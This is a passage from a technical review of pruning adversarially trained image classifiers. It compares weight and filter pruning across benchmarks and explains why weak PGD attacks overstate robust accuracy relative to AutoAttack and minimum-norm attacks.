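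The limit is also very loose. In the experiments, future rewards lose 1% of their value per step, so V and Ṽ cannot differ by more than 200 times the largest single reward. For hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, α is about 19,800 times that reward, c is about 4 and ε is 0.075. The theorem's limit is therefore lower than this maximum only if L̃ is below about 0.034, and a policy that insensitive to its observations could hardly control a robot.

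The experimental results are more mixed than the title implies. On hopper, robustness improved up to about 40% sparsity, after which performance without attacks began to suffer. On walker2d, a two-legged robot, robustness collapsed beyond 50%. Pedley's team also compared the worst of five training runs with the unpruned baseline, at the sparsity that worked best on average. The pruned policy did worse in seven of twelve combinations of robot and pruning method, and magnitude pruning on walker2d kept only 53% of the baseline's reward under attack.

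### Why the theorem does not protect an image classifier

Robust accuracy requires a correct prediction as well as a stable one. In the linear classifier with weights 1.0, 0.8 and 0.5, deleting the 0.8 weight reduces the margin lost to the attack from 0.69 to 0.45, an improvement by the theorem's standard. But it also removes 0.72 from the clean margin, so the robust margin falls from 0.68 to 0.20. Pedley and colleagues add a term for the performance lost through pruning in a later theorem. At 99% sparsity that term can easily dominate. The theorem also stops applying once fine-tuning begins, because the surviving weights can grow.

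Transferring a guarantee from one network to another requires a limit on how much their outputs differ. *Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) proves that if no class score differs by more than τ between the pruned and original networks anywhere within the perturbation budget, the margin between the correct class and its closest rival differs by at most 2τ. A proof that the pruned network's margin stays above 2τ therefore certifies the original network too. By the same argument, a dense model's certificate could cover its pruned version. After heavy pruning and 100 epochs of fine-tuning, however, τ is likely to be larger than most margins, and verifying the pruned network directly is simpler.

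## Removing whole filters or single weights

Most results so far come from networks pruned by removing individual weights throughout their layers. These networks need less storage, but on an ordinary processor they usually classify images at about the same speed as before. Removing whole filters leaves a smaller, dense network that runs faster, but it tends to reduce robust accuracy more.

### Four ways to prune one layer

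A convolutional layer's weights have four dimensions: N filters, each covering C input channels with a grid of H by W weights. We can lay them out as a table with one row per filter and one column for each position within a filter. A layer with 512 filters, 512 input channels and 3-by-3 grids has 512 rows and 4,608 columns, or 2,359,296 weights. There are four common ways to prune it:

- Weight pruning, also called irregular pruning, deletes any entries in the table.
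- Column pruning deletes a whole column, which is the weight at the same position in all 512 filters.
- Filter pruning deletes a whole row of 4,608 weights.
- Channel pruning deletes the nine neighbouring columns that read one input channel.

Ye and colleagues point out that filter and channel pruning are essentially equivalent, because deleting a filter also removes a channel from the next layer's input.

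Because of this, "50% pruned" can mean different things. Suppose two layers of this size follow each other, and we delete half the filters in both. The second layer keeps 256 rows, but it also loses half its input channels, so it keeps only 2,304 columns. That leaves 589,824 weights, a quarter of the original number, while weight pruning at 50% would leave half. The relative difference grows at higher settings. Deleting 90% of the filters in every layer leaves only about 1% of the weights, compared with 10% for weight pruning.

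For a given number of weights, the best irregular mask can't be worse than the best filter mask, because weight pruning can also remove whole filters. There are also far more irregular masks to choose from, with more than 10 to the power 710,000 ways to keep half of the weights, compared with about 10¹⁵³ ways to keep half of the 512 filters. But no pruning method finds the best mask, so filter pruning can still give better results in an experiment.

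### Storage, arithmetic and time

A weight-pruned layer, unlike a filter-pruned one, has to store the positions of its surviving weights. The simplest way is a list with one bit for each original weight, which takes up 0.29 megabytes in the example. At 90% sparsity the layer then shrinks from 9.4 megabytes to 1.24, or 13% of its original size. With 8-bit weights, the list takes up more space than the surviving weights, and the layer shrinks only to 22% of its dense 8-bit size. This matters because 8-bit weights are otherwise a useful way to save space. Sehwag and colleagues found that they lowered the clean and robust accuracy of HYDRA's networks by less than half a point each, even at 99% sparsity.

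Filter pruning also reduces the memory a network needs while it runs. VGG-16's first layer has only 1,728 weights, but it turns each CIFAR-10 image into 65,536 numbers. Deleting half its filters halves that output. Weight pruning removes a channel of output only if it deletes every weight in a filter.

Both forms of pruning reduce the number of multiplications, but weight pruning rarely saves a proportional amount of time. Zhong, You and colleagues explain in *One Less Reason for Filter-Pruning* (2023) that randomly scattered zeros prevent a processor from reusing data efficiently. Such networks are hard to speed up without special indexing, software for sparse matrices or dedicated chips.

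N:M sparsity is a compromise in which every block of M neighbouring weights keeps at most N. NVIDIA's data-centre graphics processors have supported the 2:4 pattern since 2020 and can multiply such matrices at up to twice their normal peak rate. A heavily pruned network could save much more in theory. If a layer is 90% sparse and its surviving weights are scattered evenly, fewer than 0.4% of its blocks contain more than two of them. The layer would fit the 2:4 pattern after losing about 1% of those weights, but the processor would still process it as half full, so it would run at most twice as fast rather than ten times.

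### The 2019 comparison with ADMM

ADMM can produce any of these patterns, because only its projection step depends on the pattern. For column pruning, it ranks columns the same way it ranks filters. Ye and colleagues used ADMM to compare irregular, column and filter pruning of VGG-16 and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, measuring robust accuracy under 10-step PGD at 8/255. Irregular pruning gave the highest clean and robust accuracy, and filter pruning gave the lowest. The irregular networks kept their accuracy at every size tested, which Ye's team attributed to sparsity reducing overfitting.

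They published this comparison as a graph, but Piras and colleagues list approximate values in their survey. At the smallest size, ResNet-18 had about 47% robust accuracy with irregular pruning and 39% with filter pruning. VGG-16 had about 45% and 35%.

These gaps of 8 and 10 points probably exaggerate the harm of removing filters. The survey lists both kinds of network as 93.75% pruned, but irregular pruning then leaves a sixteenth of the weights, while filter pruning leaves a sixteenth of the filters in each layer and so only about 0.4% of the weights. A filter-pruned ResNet-18 that keeps a sixteenth of its weights is four times as wide as the one the survey lists at 93.75%, and Ye's team reported 47.2% for it, the same as for irregular pruning. (The survey gives about 44%, which would leave a gap of 3 points.) For VGG-16, the matching filter-pruned network had about 41%, which reduces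 the gap from 10 points to 4.

### HYDRA with half the filters

Removing half the filters of a VGG-16 with HYDRA reduced its robust accuracy more than removing 99% of its individual weights, although it left about 25 times as many weights. Sehwag and colleagues measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 using PGD with 50 steps and 10 restarts at 8/255. Removing half the filters lowered it from about 51% to 38.0% with HYDRA and to 34.7% with magnitude pruning. Removing 99% of the individual weights with HYDRA lowered it to 41.7%.

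Removing half the filters does not always reduce robustness this much. In the benchmark by Piras and colleagues, ADMM also removed half the filters of a VGG-16, and robust accuracy fell only from 41.6% to 39.7% (AutoAttack, 8/255). This is probably because HYDRA freezes the weights and starts its search with half the filters already missing, whereas ADMM shrinks the unwanted filters over many rounds while the other weights adjust.

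### How HARP learns channel masks

HARP also freezes the weights, but it starts with almost every channel and removes channels during the search. The appendix to *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* describes three changes from HARP's weight-pruning version.

HARP gives each input channel a single score, which starts out proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the weights applied to that channel. By the chain rule, the score's gradient is the sum of each weight's value times that weight's gradient. If three weights contribute −0.6, +0.5 and −0.1, the channel's total is only −0.2. The first weight is valuable under attack and the second is harmful, but HARP has to keep or delete them together.

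The size penalty keeps its form but counts floating-point operations (FLOPs), the arithmetic needed to classify one image, instead of weights. VGG-16's second layer has 36,864 weights and applies them at 1,024 positions in a CIFAR-10 image, which takes 37.7 million multiplications. One of its last convolutional layers has 64 times as many weights but applies them at only four positions, which takes 9.4 million. The second layer therefore adds little to a penalty on weights but is one of the largest contributors to a penalty on FLOPs, which increases the pressure to prune it. As a result, the layer budgets that HARP finds for single weights may be a poor guide to the ones it needs for channels.

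The last change applies to residual networks, where a shortcut layer takes the same input as the first layer of the block it bypasses. The two layers must therefore have the same number of channels, so HARP trains a budget for the block's first layer and copies it to the shortcut.

Zhao and Wressnegger compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with equal amounts of arithmetic, using 10-step PGD at 8/255. ADMM performed about as well as HARP until the networks needed only a quarter of the original arithmetic, but was worse at a tenth and a twentieth. HYDRA's accuracy fell sharply even when the arithmetic was only halved.

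Zhao and Wressnegger left out ANP-VS, which also prunes channels, because its published code has a flaw. The code standardizes the images, so some input values lie outside the range from 0 to 1, but it then clips the attacked images to that range, which weakens the attack. With this preprocessing, they measured 57.3% robust accuracy for VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, close to the published 56.2% (40-step PGD, budget 0.03). When they scaled the inputs to between 0 and 1 instead, robust accuracy fell to 31.1% and clean accuracy fell from 88.3% to 76.3%. The apparent advantage of ANP-VS over dense adversarial training is therefore unreliable.

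### The benchmark results

Piras and colleagues tested four methods on both single weights and filters. These are the robust accuracies on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at 8/255:

| Network and method | 90% of weights removed | 50% of filters removed | 75% of filters removed | 90% of filters removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ADMM | 43.68% | 42.68% | 40.79% | 37.30% |
| ResNet-18, HARP | 45.40% | 42.73% | 42.09% | 41.59% |
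| ResNet-18, PwoA | 45.35% | 44.79% | 37.85% | 28.56% |
| ResNet-18, TwinRep | 42.93% | 45.58% | 45.21% | 44.30% |
| VGG-16, ADMM | 39.92% | 39.67% | 37.74% | 31.79% |
| VGG-16, HARP | 42.83% | 40.01% | 39.14% | 35.62% |
| VGG-16, PwoA | 30.49% | 30.15% | 24.91% | 18.39% |
| VGG-16, TwinRep | 41.84% | 43.13% | 42.77% | 42.14% |

At 90% sparsity, the setting shared by both forms of pruning, ADMM, HARP and PwoA lost 4 to 17 points more with filter pruning than with weight pruning. Piras and colleagues conclude that weight pruning tolerates high sparsity better because it is more flexible.

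Part of the difference again comes from how the survey counts sparsity, which it defines as the share of units removed, whether weights or filters. A network with a tenth of its filters has roughly 1% of its weights, so it should be compared with a weight-pruned network at 99% sparsity. At that sparsity, ADMM had 37.2% for ResNet-18 and 31.3% for VGG-16, almost exactly what it had with a tenth of the filters. PwoA had 29.0% and 15.4%, and it did better on VGG-16 with filter pruning. Only HARP was clearly less robust with filter pruning than with weight pruning, by 3.9 and 6.4 points. This comparison is rough because the benchmark's tables don't give the number of weights left in each network, but it suggests that removing whole filters instead of single weights reduces robustness much less than the results at 90% sparsity would suggest.

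PwoA declines for a different reason. On ResNet-18, it was the second-best filter method at 50%, but between 50% and 90% its clean accuracy fell by only 7 points while its robust accuracy fell by 16. PwoA trains the pruned network only on clean images, and a small network can evidently match its robust teacher on these images without copying the behaviour that made the teacher robust.

### Why TwinRep is the exception

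TwinRep writes each weight as a product of two factors, which shrinks most weights during training. On CIFAR-10, it was more robust with 90% of its filters removed than with 90% of its weights removed, by 1.4 points for ResNet-18 and 0.3 for VGG-16. On SVHN, removing weights gave better results, as it usually does, with 46.7% for weights and 45.1% for filters on ResNet-18, and 45.5% and 44.8% on VGG-16 (AutoAttack, 8/255). Removing filters instead of weights thus reduces TwinRep's robustness very little, if at all, on either dataset, which is harder to explain than the small advantage of filter pruning on CIFAR-10.

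Piras and colleagues suggest that TwinRep benefits from ranking filters across the whole network instead of removing the same share from every layer. This may explain why it beats ADMM on filters, but not why filters do better than weights, because TwinRep ranks single weights across the whole network too.

Alternatively, TwinRep may shrink all the weights in some filters close to zero, so that deleting those filters does little damage. Consistent with this, robust accuracy fell by only 1.3 points for ResNet-18 and 1.0 for VGG-16 as the share of filters removed rose from 50% to 90%.

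The filter-pruned networks may also be larger than the 90% label suggests. TwinRep's ResNet-18 had 78.4% clean accuracy with supposedly a tenth of its filters. Ye's adversarially trained ResNet-18 with a quarter of the usual filters in every layer had 77.4%, and TwinRep's network with 1% of its weights had only 65.0%. Keeping a tenth of the filters in every layer would leave about 1% of the weights, but a ranking across the whole network can remove many more filters from some layers than from others, so the share left could be far from 1%. Counting the weights in the saved networks would show their actual size.

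### Channel pruning with S2AP

Piras's group also tested S2AP, their method for making the mask search less sensitive to small changes in the scores, on channel pruning. In the S2AP experiments by Piras and colleagues, the pruned networks needed 4 or 15 times less arithmetic than the dense ones. If every layer keeps the same share of its channels, this corresponds to keeping about a half or a quarter of them. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, according to the paper under AutoAttack:

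| Network and reduction in arithmetic | HARP | HARP with S2AP | HYDRA | HYDRA with S2AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, 4 times | 49.60% | 50.36% | 49.32% | 50.85% |
| ResNet-18, 15 times | 48.28% | 48.63% | 38.69% | 39.79% |
| VGG-16, 4 times | 47.37% | 48.18% | 47.02% | 47.33% |
| VGG-16, 15 times | 37.38% | 37.17% | 33.15% | 34.53% |

S2AP helped in seven of eight cases, by 0.3 to 1.5 points. The table has no measure of spread, so the smaller gains could be noise. HARP's advantage over HYDRA is much clearer when pruning cuts arithmetic by a factor of 15, reaching 9.6 points for ResNet-18.

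The absolute numbers are suspiciously high. The dense VGG-16 had 45.1% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, less than any of the four versions pruned to a quarter of the arithmetic. HYDRA's 47.0% also contradicts earlier work, in which Sehwag lost 13 points after removing half the filters and Zhao and Wressnegger found a sharp decline at half the arithmetic. The channel figures might come from PGD instead of AutoAttack, since the same dense VGG-16 scored 49.7% under 10-step PGD in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning*. Until someone retests these networks, comparisons within the table are more reliable than comparisons with other AutoAttack results.

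### Grouped kernels

A kernel is the small grid of weights that a filter applies to one input channel. Deleting individual kernels is more flexible than deleting whole filters, but it leaves irregular gaps. Grouped kernel pruning avoids these gaps by dividing the filters into equal groups and deleting the same input channels for every filter in a group. The deleted channels can differ between groups, but each group must lose the same number. After some reordering, the result is a grouped convolution, which standard software supports.

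In a layer with six filters and six input channels, channel pruning can keep half the channels in 20 ways. If we divide the filters into three pairs and let each pair keep its own three channels, there are 20³, or 8,000, ways. If we could delete any half of the 36 kernels, there would be about nine billion. Grouping therefore recovers only a small fraction of the choices that channel pruning rules out, but it keeps the pruned layer dense.

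Zhong and colleagues used this freedom in a method called SR-GKP, which favours smooth kernels. Earlier research had linked smooth kernels to robustness because they respond less to fine detail in an image. For a kernel with entries kᵢ, they measure

$$\sum_i\ \sum_{j\ \text{next to}\ i}\left|k_j^2-k_i^2\right|$$

where a lower value means a smoother kernel. The squares make this an odd measure. A chequerboard of +1 and −1 responds strongly to fine detail, yet it scores zero, as smooth as a kernel whose entries are all equal.

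The method sorts the filters by smoothness and deals them out to the groups in a back-and-forth order, so that no group gets mostly smooth or mostly rough filters. It then builds the set of kernels to keep in each group step by step, tracking several candidate sets. At each step it ranks the candidate sets by how much their kernels differ from one another and by how smooth those kernels are, and keeps the sets with the best weighted average of the two ranks. Deleting only the roughest kernels greatly reduced clean accuracy. Choosing the kernels requires no images, and fine-tuning uses only clean images.

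On CIFAR-10, SR-GKP removed about 43% of the weights and arithmetic operations from a ResNet-56. Clean accuracy rose from 93.2% to 94.1%, and accuracy under 3-step PGD at 8/255 rose from 42.6% to 44.9%. Zhong and colleagues call this robustness "free" because it requires no more resources than ordinary pruning. They report each measure at its own best epoch, which inflates the results of every method that produces many versions of a network.

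The attack is too weak to support a claim of robustness. Its three steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 6/255 from where the attack starts, so without a random start it can't use the full budget. In Ye's experiments with 10-step PGD at 8/255, normally trained ResNets of every width had 0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. If a normally trained network scores 43%, the attack almost certainly stopped too early.

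ADMM with adversarial training reached 61.2% under the same 3-step attack, though its clean accuracy was only 78.4%. Zhong and colleagues argue that ADMM's defence fails to generalize, because it scored 27.8% against a one-step attack with a budget of 0.1, while SR-GKP scored 45.2%. That budget is about 25/255, three times the one normally used for adversarial training on CIFAR-10, so the result is weak evidence about robustness at 8/255. Piras and colleagues couldn't fix SR-GKP's code or extend it to the networks in their benchmark, so it has no AutoAttack result there. The grouped pattern itself remains useful and could also work with a robust loss.

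### Which comparison is fair?

Comparing networks that have lost the same percentage of weights or filters is the least fair option, because the filter-pruned network ends up much smaller. When storage or download size is the limit, it is reasonable to compare networks with the same number of weights, if the count includes the positions of the surviving weights. Even then, weight pruning has an advantage because it has more possible masks to choose from.

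The amount of arithmetic a network needs reflects the resources used to run it better than its number of weights does, and the two measures can rank networks differently. A VGG-16 that keeps most of the weights in its early layers can have few weights overall and still need a lot of arithmetic. But counting just the multiplications by nonzero weights is accurate only if the processor skips every zero, so it overstates the savings from weight pruning on ordinary hardware.

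For someone with a particular device and a deadline, the fairest way to compare filter and weight pruning is at equal latency, the time needed to classify an image. Only filter pruning can reduce latency on a processor that can't skip zeros. Weight pruning might do better on a chip built for sparse networks. The result could also depend on whether the device handles one image at a time or a large batch.

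None of the comparisons between weight and filter pruning above reports running times or energy use for adversarially trained networks. They also leave out 2:4 masks, so it is unknown how much robust accuracy that pattern loses or how much grouped kernels help under adversarial training. The AutoAttack benchmark doesn't include column pruning, which ranked between weight and filter pruning in 2019. A useful test would be to prune copies of one robust dense model in each of these ways until they all take the same time on the same device, then fine-tune them identically and attack them with AutoAttack.

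## Testing pruned networks with strong attacks

Most published robust accuracies for pruned networks are measured with PGD. Whoever runs the test chooses the number of steps, the step size and the loss function, and a bad choice of any of them makes a network look more robust than it is.

### How a weak attack inflates robust accuracy

A PGD test with too few steps, like the 3-step test of SR-GKP, may be unable to use the full perturbation budget. Piras and colleagues found that three of the 26 methods in their survey had been tested with fewer than 10 PGD steps.

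The number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength because extra steps help only if they are the right size. Ten steps of 0.1/255 move a pixel value by at most 1/255, while a step of 16/255 moves it from one end of its allowed range to the other whenever the gradient changes sign. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes. The loss levelled off after a few steps at all but the smallest sizes, and the smallest sizes did no better in the end.

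The loss function can fail too. PGD usually follows the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, −log p_y, where p_y is the probability that the network gives the correct class. Writing z for the network's raw class scores, the gradient is

$$\nabla_x L=-(1-p_y)\,\nabla_x z_y+\sum_{i\ne y}p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

If the network assigns the correct class a probability close to 1, every coefficient in the loss gradient is close to zero. Suppose three classes have scores of 3, 1 and 0. Multiplying all the scores by 100 changes no prediction, but the probability of the second class drops to about 10⁻⁸⁷, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, although the network is exactly as vulnerable as before.

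One CIFAR-10 network in Croce and Hein's tests had 81.3% clean accuracy. Its robust accuracy was 79.7% against their cross-entropy attack (budget 0.031) but only 40.2% against the full AutoAttack. Dividing the network's output scores by a constant made ordinary PGD much more effective.

Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients fail to lead an attack to input changes that would fool the network. Random components and discontinuous functions can cause it. Pruning alone should not, because the pruning mask is fixed before any attack. The pruned network is an ordinary network with some weights set to zero, and its gradients work as usual.

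Croce and Hein's averages over 43 robust networks suggest that the loss matters more than the step size. With the cross-entropy loss, the most effective fixed-step PGD left 54.8% robust accuracy (perturbation budgets ranged from 4/255 to 0.3, depending on the dataset). Adjusting the step size automatically lowered this to 54.0%, changing only the loss lowered it to 50.5%, and making both changes lowered it to 48.5%.

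### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order and passes on only the images that have survived so far:

1. Auto-PGD (APGD) with the cross-entropy loss. It takes 100 steps, starting with a step size of twice the budget. At set points, the first after 22 steps, it halves the step size if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image found so far.
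2. APGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores. It aims at nine wrong classes in turn, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.
3. FAB, which approximates the boundary between two classes by a flat surface and looks for the nearest point across it.
4. Square Attack, which changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help. It makes up to 5,000 queries and sees only the class scores, so masked gradients can't mislead it.

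The loss in the second attack is a version of the difference of logits ratio (DLR). With z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ for the highest and third-highest scores, the basic form is

$$\mathrm{DLR}=-\frac{z_y-\max_{i\ne y}z_i}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

For scores of 3, 1 and 0 it equals −2/3, and it still equals −2/3 after multiplying them all by 100.

Croce and Hein tested 49 networks from published papers on defences. AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper for all but one, and the difference exceeded 10 points for 13 of them. Networks trained with standard adversarial training had smaller drops. Mądry's CIFAR-10 network, for instance, went from a reported 47.0% to 44.0% at 8/255.

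Each attack did badly on at least one network. The cross-entropy version of APGD was up to 89 points worse than the best of the four attacks, Square Attack was up to 70 points worse, and FAB was up to 59. The targeted DLR version of APGD was never more than 12 points worse.

In *Less Is More?*, Melis, Scionis and colleagues (2025) measured how many images each attack fooled that the earlier ones had not, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and a budget of 8/255. The table shows the cumulative share of images fooled after each attack, without random starting points.

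| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | Adding targeted APGD | Adding FAB | Adding Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide residual network | 28.6% | 32.2% | 32.2% | 32.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 38.8% | 41.4% | 41.4% | 41.4% |
| Vision transformer | 40.3% | 41.8% | 41.9% | 41.9% |
| ResNet-18 with masked gradients | 64.3% | 75.6% | 75.6% | 86.5% |

For the wide network, the first two attacks took about 1,440 forward and backward passes per image, and all four took about 6,680. Melis and colleagues recommend running only the first two on ordinary robust networks and all four when gradient masking is suspected. But the person testing a new method may not know whether it masks gradients. FAB looks easier to drop, since it added almost nothing even on the masked network. Checking a few hundred images with Square Attack would take little compute.

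None of these four networks had pruned weights. The paper calls the last one sparse because each layer passes on only its strongest signals. Which signals pass depends on the image, so the output can jump, whereas a pruning mask is the same for every image.

### Finding the smallest change that works

PGD and AutoAttack test one budget at a time. A minimum-norm attack instead looks for the smallest change that fools the network:

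$$\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_\infty\quad\text{subject to}\quad z_y(x+\delta)-\max_{i\ne y}z_i(x+\delta)<0$$

In *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, Pintor, Brendel and colleagues (2021) proposed FMN, an attack that alternately adjusts the budget ε and takes a gradient step towards a wrong class, projecting the result back into that budget.

Until the attack first succeeds, FMN estimates the distance to the decision boundary by dividing the margin by the sum of the gradient's absolute values. If the margin on the original image is 2 and the sum is 50, the estimate is 0.04, or about 10/255. Once the attack has succeeded, FMN multiplies ε by 1 − γ whenever the network misclassifies the current image and by 1 + γ whenever it doesn't. With γ at 0.05, a success at 10/255 lowers ε to 9.5/255, and a failure there raises it to about 9.98/255. Since γ falls towards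 zero, ε settles near the distance to the boundary.

The distances from one run give robust accuracy at every budget. Suppose a network misclassifies one of five images without any attack, and the other four must be changed by 3/255, 6/255, 9/255 and 14/255 before it misclassifies them. Robust accuracy is 80% with no attack, 60% at 4/255, 40% at 8/255 and 20% at 12/255. Plotting robust accuracy against the budget gives a robustness curve.

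The far end of the curve is a useful check on the attack. At a budget of 128/255, an attacker can turn every image into the same grey square, so no network can exceed 10% accuracy on ten equally common classes. If the curve stays above 10% there, the attack is failing.

Poorly chosen settings make the distances FMN finds too long. In *HO-FMN*, Mura, Floris and colleagues (2024) made the loss, the optimizer and the step-size schedule interchangeable, which gives 12 combinations. For each combination, they tried 32 groups of settings on a batch of 128 images. They picked the first eight almost at random, then used a statistical model to predict which settings would give the lowest median distance and tried the promising ones.

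The tuned attack found more errors than the better of the two untargeted APGD versions on seven of nine CIFAR-10 networks (8/255) and all three ImageNet networks (4/255). Mura and colleagues didn't compare it with the full AutoAttack, so these results don't justify replacing AutoAttack for tests at a single perturbation budget.

HO-FMN's main advantage is that one run gives the whole curve of robust accuracy against perturbation size. A run took about 5 seconds, while finding the smallest successful perturbations by running APGD repeatedly took about 20. However, tuning a single combination took 263 seconds, so HO-FMN saves time overall only on a large test set.

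### Twelve pruned networks retested in 2023

In *Samples on Thin Ice*, Piras and colleagues retested networks pruned with ATMC, ADMM and HYDRA on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images. They used a version of AutoAttack with extra attacks and restarts, presumably at the usual 8/255. The earlier figures came from the original papers or from the output of the released training code.

| Method and network | Sparsity | Reported robust accuracy | AutoAttack | Drop in points |
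|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 90% | 43.78% | 38.20% | 5.58 |
| ATMC, ResNet-34 | 95% | 43.24% | 36.30% | 6.94 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 90% | 41.83% | 36.90% | 4.93 |
| ATMC, ResNet-18 | 95% | 42.75% | 35.70% | 7.05 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 90% | 43.37% | 44.07% | −0.70 |
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 95% | 44.17% | 43.00% | 1.17 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 90% | 43.56% | 40.50% | 3.06 |
| ADMM, VGG-16 | 95% | 43.96% | 38.20% | 5.76 |
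| HYDRA, wide network | 90% | 55.20% | 52.80% | 2.40 |
| HYDRA, wide network | 95% | 54.20% | 50.90% | 3.30 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 90% | 49.50% | 46.70% | 2.80 |
| HYDRA, VGG-16 | 95% | 48.70% | 45.10% | 3.60 |

(The drops here are recalculated from the two accuracy columns. The paper prints 2.23 for ATMC's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity and 3.60 for ADMM's VGG-16 at 90%, which don't match its own figures.)

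Eleven of the 12 networks had lower robust accuracy than reported, and the average drop over all 12 was 3.8 points. The exception, ADMM's ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, scored 0.7 points higher than reported. A stronger attack can't raise robust accuracy on the same network and images, so something else must have differed. With 1,000 images, chance alone gives a standard error of about 1.6 points. The 44.07% is also slightly suspect, because accuracy on 1,000 images can only be a multiple of 0.1%.

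The reported figures were also misleading about how extra sparsity affects robustness. In three of the six pairs, the network at 95% sparsity had higher reported robust accuracy than the one at 90%, but lower accuracy under AutoAttack. For ADMM's VGG-16, a reported gain of 0.4 points became a loss of 2.3.

Piras and colleagues then used FMN to examine which images the pruned networks got wrong without any attack. Across the 12 networks, pruning turned between 3.2% and 6.0% of the test images from right to wrong, and between 1.1% and 5.0% from wrong to right. The newly misclassified images mostly lay close to the dense model's decision boundary. If we pick at random one of these images and one that both the dense and pruned networks classified correctly, the first is closer to the boundary 89% to 96% of the time, depending on the pruned network.

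An attacker could probably have fooled the dense model on many of those images anyway. Misclassifying them after pruning lowers clean accuracy and robust accuracy at small perturbation budgets, but may leave robust accuracy at 8/255 unchanged.

### How the 2025 benchmark worked

Piras and colleagues surveyed 26 pruning methods drawn from more than 50 papers. By their count, only nine had been tested with AutoAttack, though their table marks ten. A few of the others are older than AutoAttack. Only HYDRA had results at several attack budgets, and no method had a full robustness curve.

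Piras and colleagues report 11 available implementations, and their results cover ten methods. Four of these can also prune filters, which gives 14 variants. Each variant was meant to produce a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN at three levels of sparsity, for a planned total of 168 networks. They trained the networks themselves and ran AutoAttack at 8/255 on the whole test set.

Fourteen of the 168 results are blank, all of them on SVHN. Several methods' code did not support that dataset, so the benchmark team had to extend it, and some networks then failed to train. ADMM has no SVHN results for filter pruning or for ResNet-18. A network with a reported result may still barely work. One lottery-ticket method left a ResNet-18 with 36.7% clean accuracy at 99% sparsity. Piras and colleagues therefore base their conclusions mainly on CIFAR-10.

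Besides MAD, the method from *Drawing Robust Scratch Tickets* also did worse there than in its published results, by about 15 points. The error may lie in the original result or in the attempt to reproduce it, and only the original saved networks could show which. The benchmark accepts such saved networks as well as new methods. Contributors run the supplied evaluation code, and the team repeats the test before adding a result to the public leaderboard.

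### Published PGD figures against AutoAttack

The survey also compares the benchmark's results with PGD figures from the original papers. These are the comparisons for weight pruning on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, again with recalculated gaps:

| Method and network | Sparsity | Published, PGD | Benchmark, AutoAttack | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADMM, ResNet-18 | 93.75% / 90% | 47.00% | 43.68% | 3.32 |
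| ADMM, VGG-16 | 93.75% / 90% | 45.00% | 39.92% | 5.08 |
| RobustBird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.09% | 43.35% | 5.74 |
| RobustBird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 47.53% | 44.60% | 2.93 |
| RobustBird, VGG-16 | 90% | 47.09% | 41.62% | 5.47 |
| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 90% | 49.30% | 42.93% | 6.37 |
| TwinRep, ResNet-18 | 95% | 47.10% | 41.47% | 5.63 |
| FlyingBird, ResNet-18 | 90% | 50.97% | 46.49% | 4.48 |
| FlyingBird, ResNet-18 | 95% | 49.62% | 46.10% | 3.52 |
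| FlyingBird, VGG-16 | 90% | 48.45% | 43.95% | 4.50 |

For filter pruning, the gaps run from 1.7 to 3.3 points.

These gaps, which Piras and colleagues present as overestimated robustness, may partly come from retraining, because the benchmark changed both the attack and the networks. Retraining alone can lower scores by several points. TwinRep's VGG-16 at 99% sparsity, for example, scored 3.6 points lower in the benchmark than in its original paper, although both tests used AutoAttack at 8/255.

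In the ADMM comparisons, the published networks were also sparser (93.75%) than the benchmark's (90%), so the benchmark's networks should have been slightly more robust. The gaps would probably be larger if the sparsities were equal.

Testing the same networks with both attacks avoids these problems. The results for HARP in *Holistic Adversarially Robust Pruning* come close to such a test. Changing from 10-step PGD to AutoAttack at 8/255 lowered the dense VGG-16's accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by 5.5 points. At 99% sparsity, the drop was 6.2 points for HARP's network and 5.3 each for HYDRA's and ADMM's. PGD overestimated the robustness of all four networks by a similar amount, and their order stayed the same. Comparisons between networks using published PGD results on CIFAR-10 may therefore be more trustworthy than the absolute accuracies, as long as one paper ran all the tests.

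On SVHN, however, AutoAttack reversed the order of HARP and HYDRA for a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES. We also can't correct old figures by subtracting a fixed amount. In the 2023 retest, the drop was larger at 95% sparsity than at 90% in all six pairs, but in the benchmark, the gap was smaller at 95% in all three pairs with results at both sparsities.

### What a single budget hides

Piras and colleagues plotted robustness curves for HARP, FlyingBird and HYDRA on CIFAR-10 at 90%, 95% and 99% sparsity. For each network, they used HO-FMN to tune the FMN attack on 2,048 images, then ran the tuned attack on the remaining images. HARP was the most robust at small perturbation budgets. FlyingBird typically led only in a narrow range around 8/255, and HYDRA led at larger budgets.

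A robustness curve starts at the network's clean accuracy, which partly explains HARP's early lead. For ResNet-18 at 90% sparsity, clean accuracy was 83.4% with HARP, 80.7% with FlyingBird and 76.7% with HYDRA. Under AutoAttack at 8/255, accuracy fell to 45.4%, 46.5% and 43.3%, respectively. HYDRA's network had the lowest accuracy at both points but also the smallest drop between them, which the 8/255 figures alone would not show.

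The best method can therefore depend on how large a change the attacker can make. An 8/255 budget is conventional, and most of these networks were trained against it. A method tuned for that budget may have no advantage at 4/255 or 12/255.

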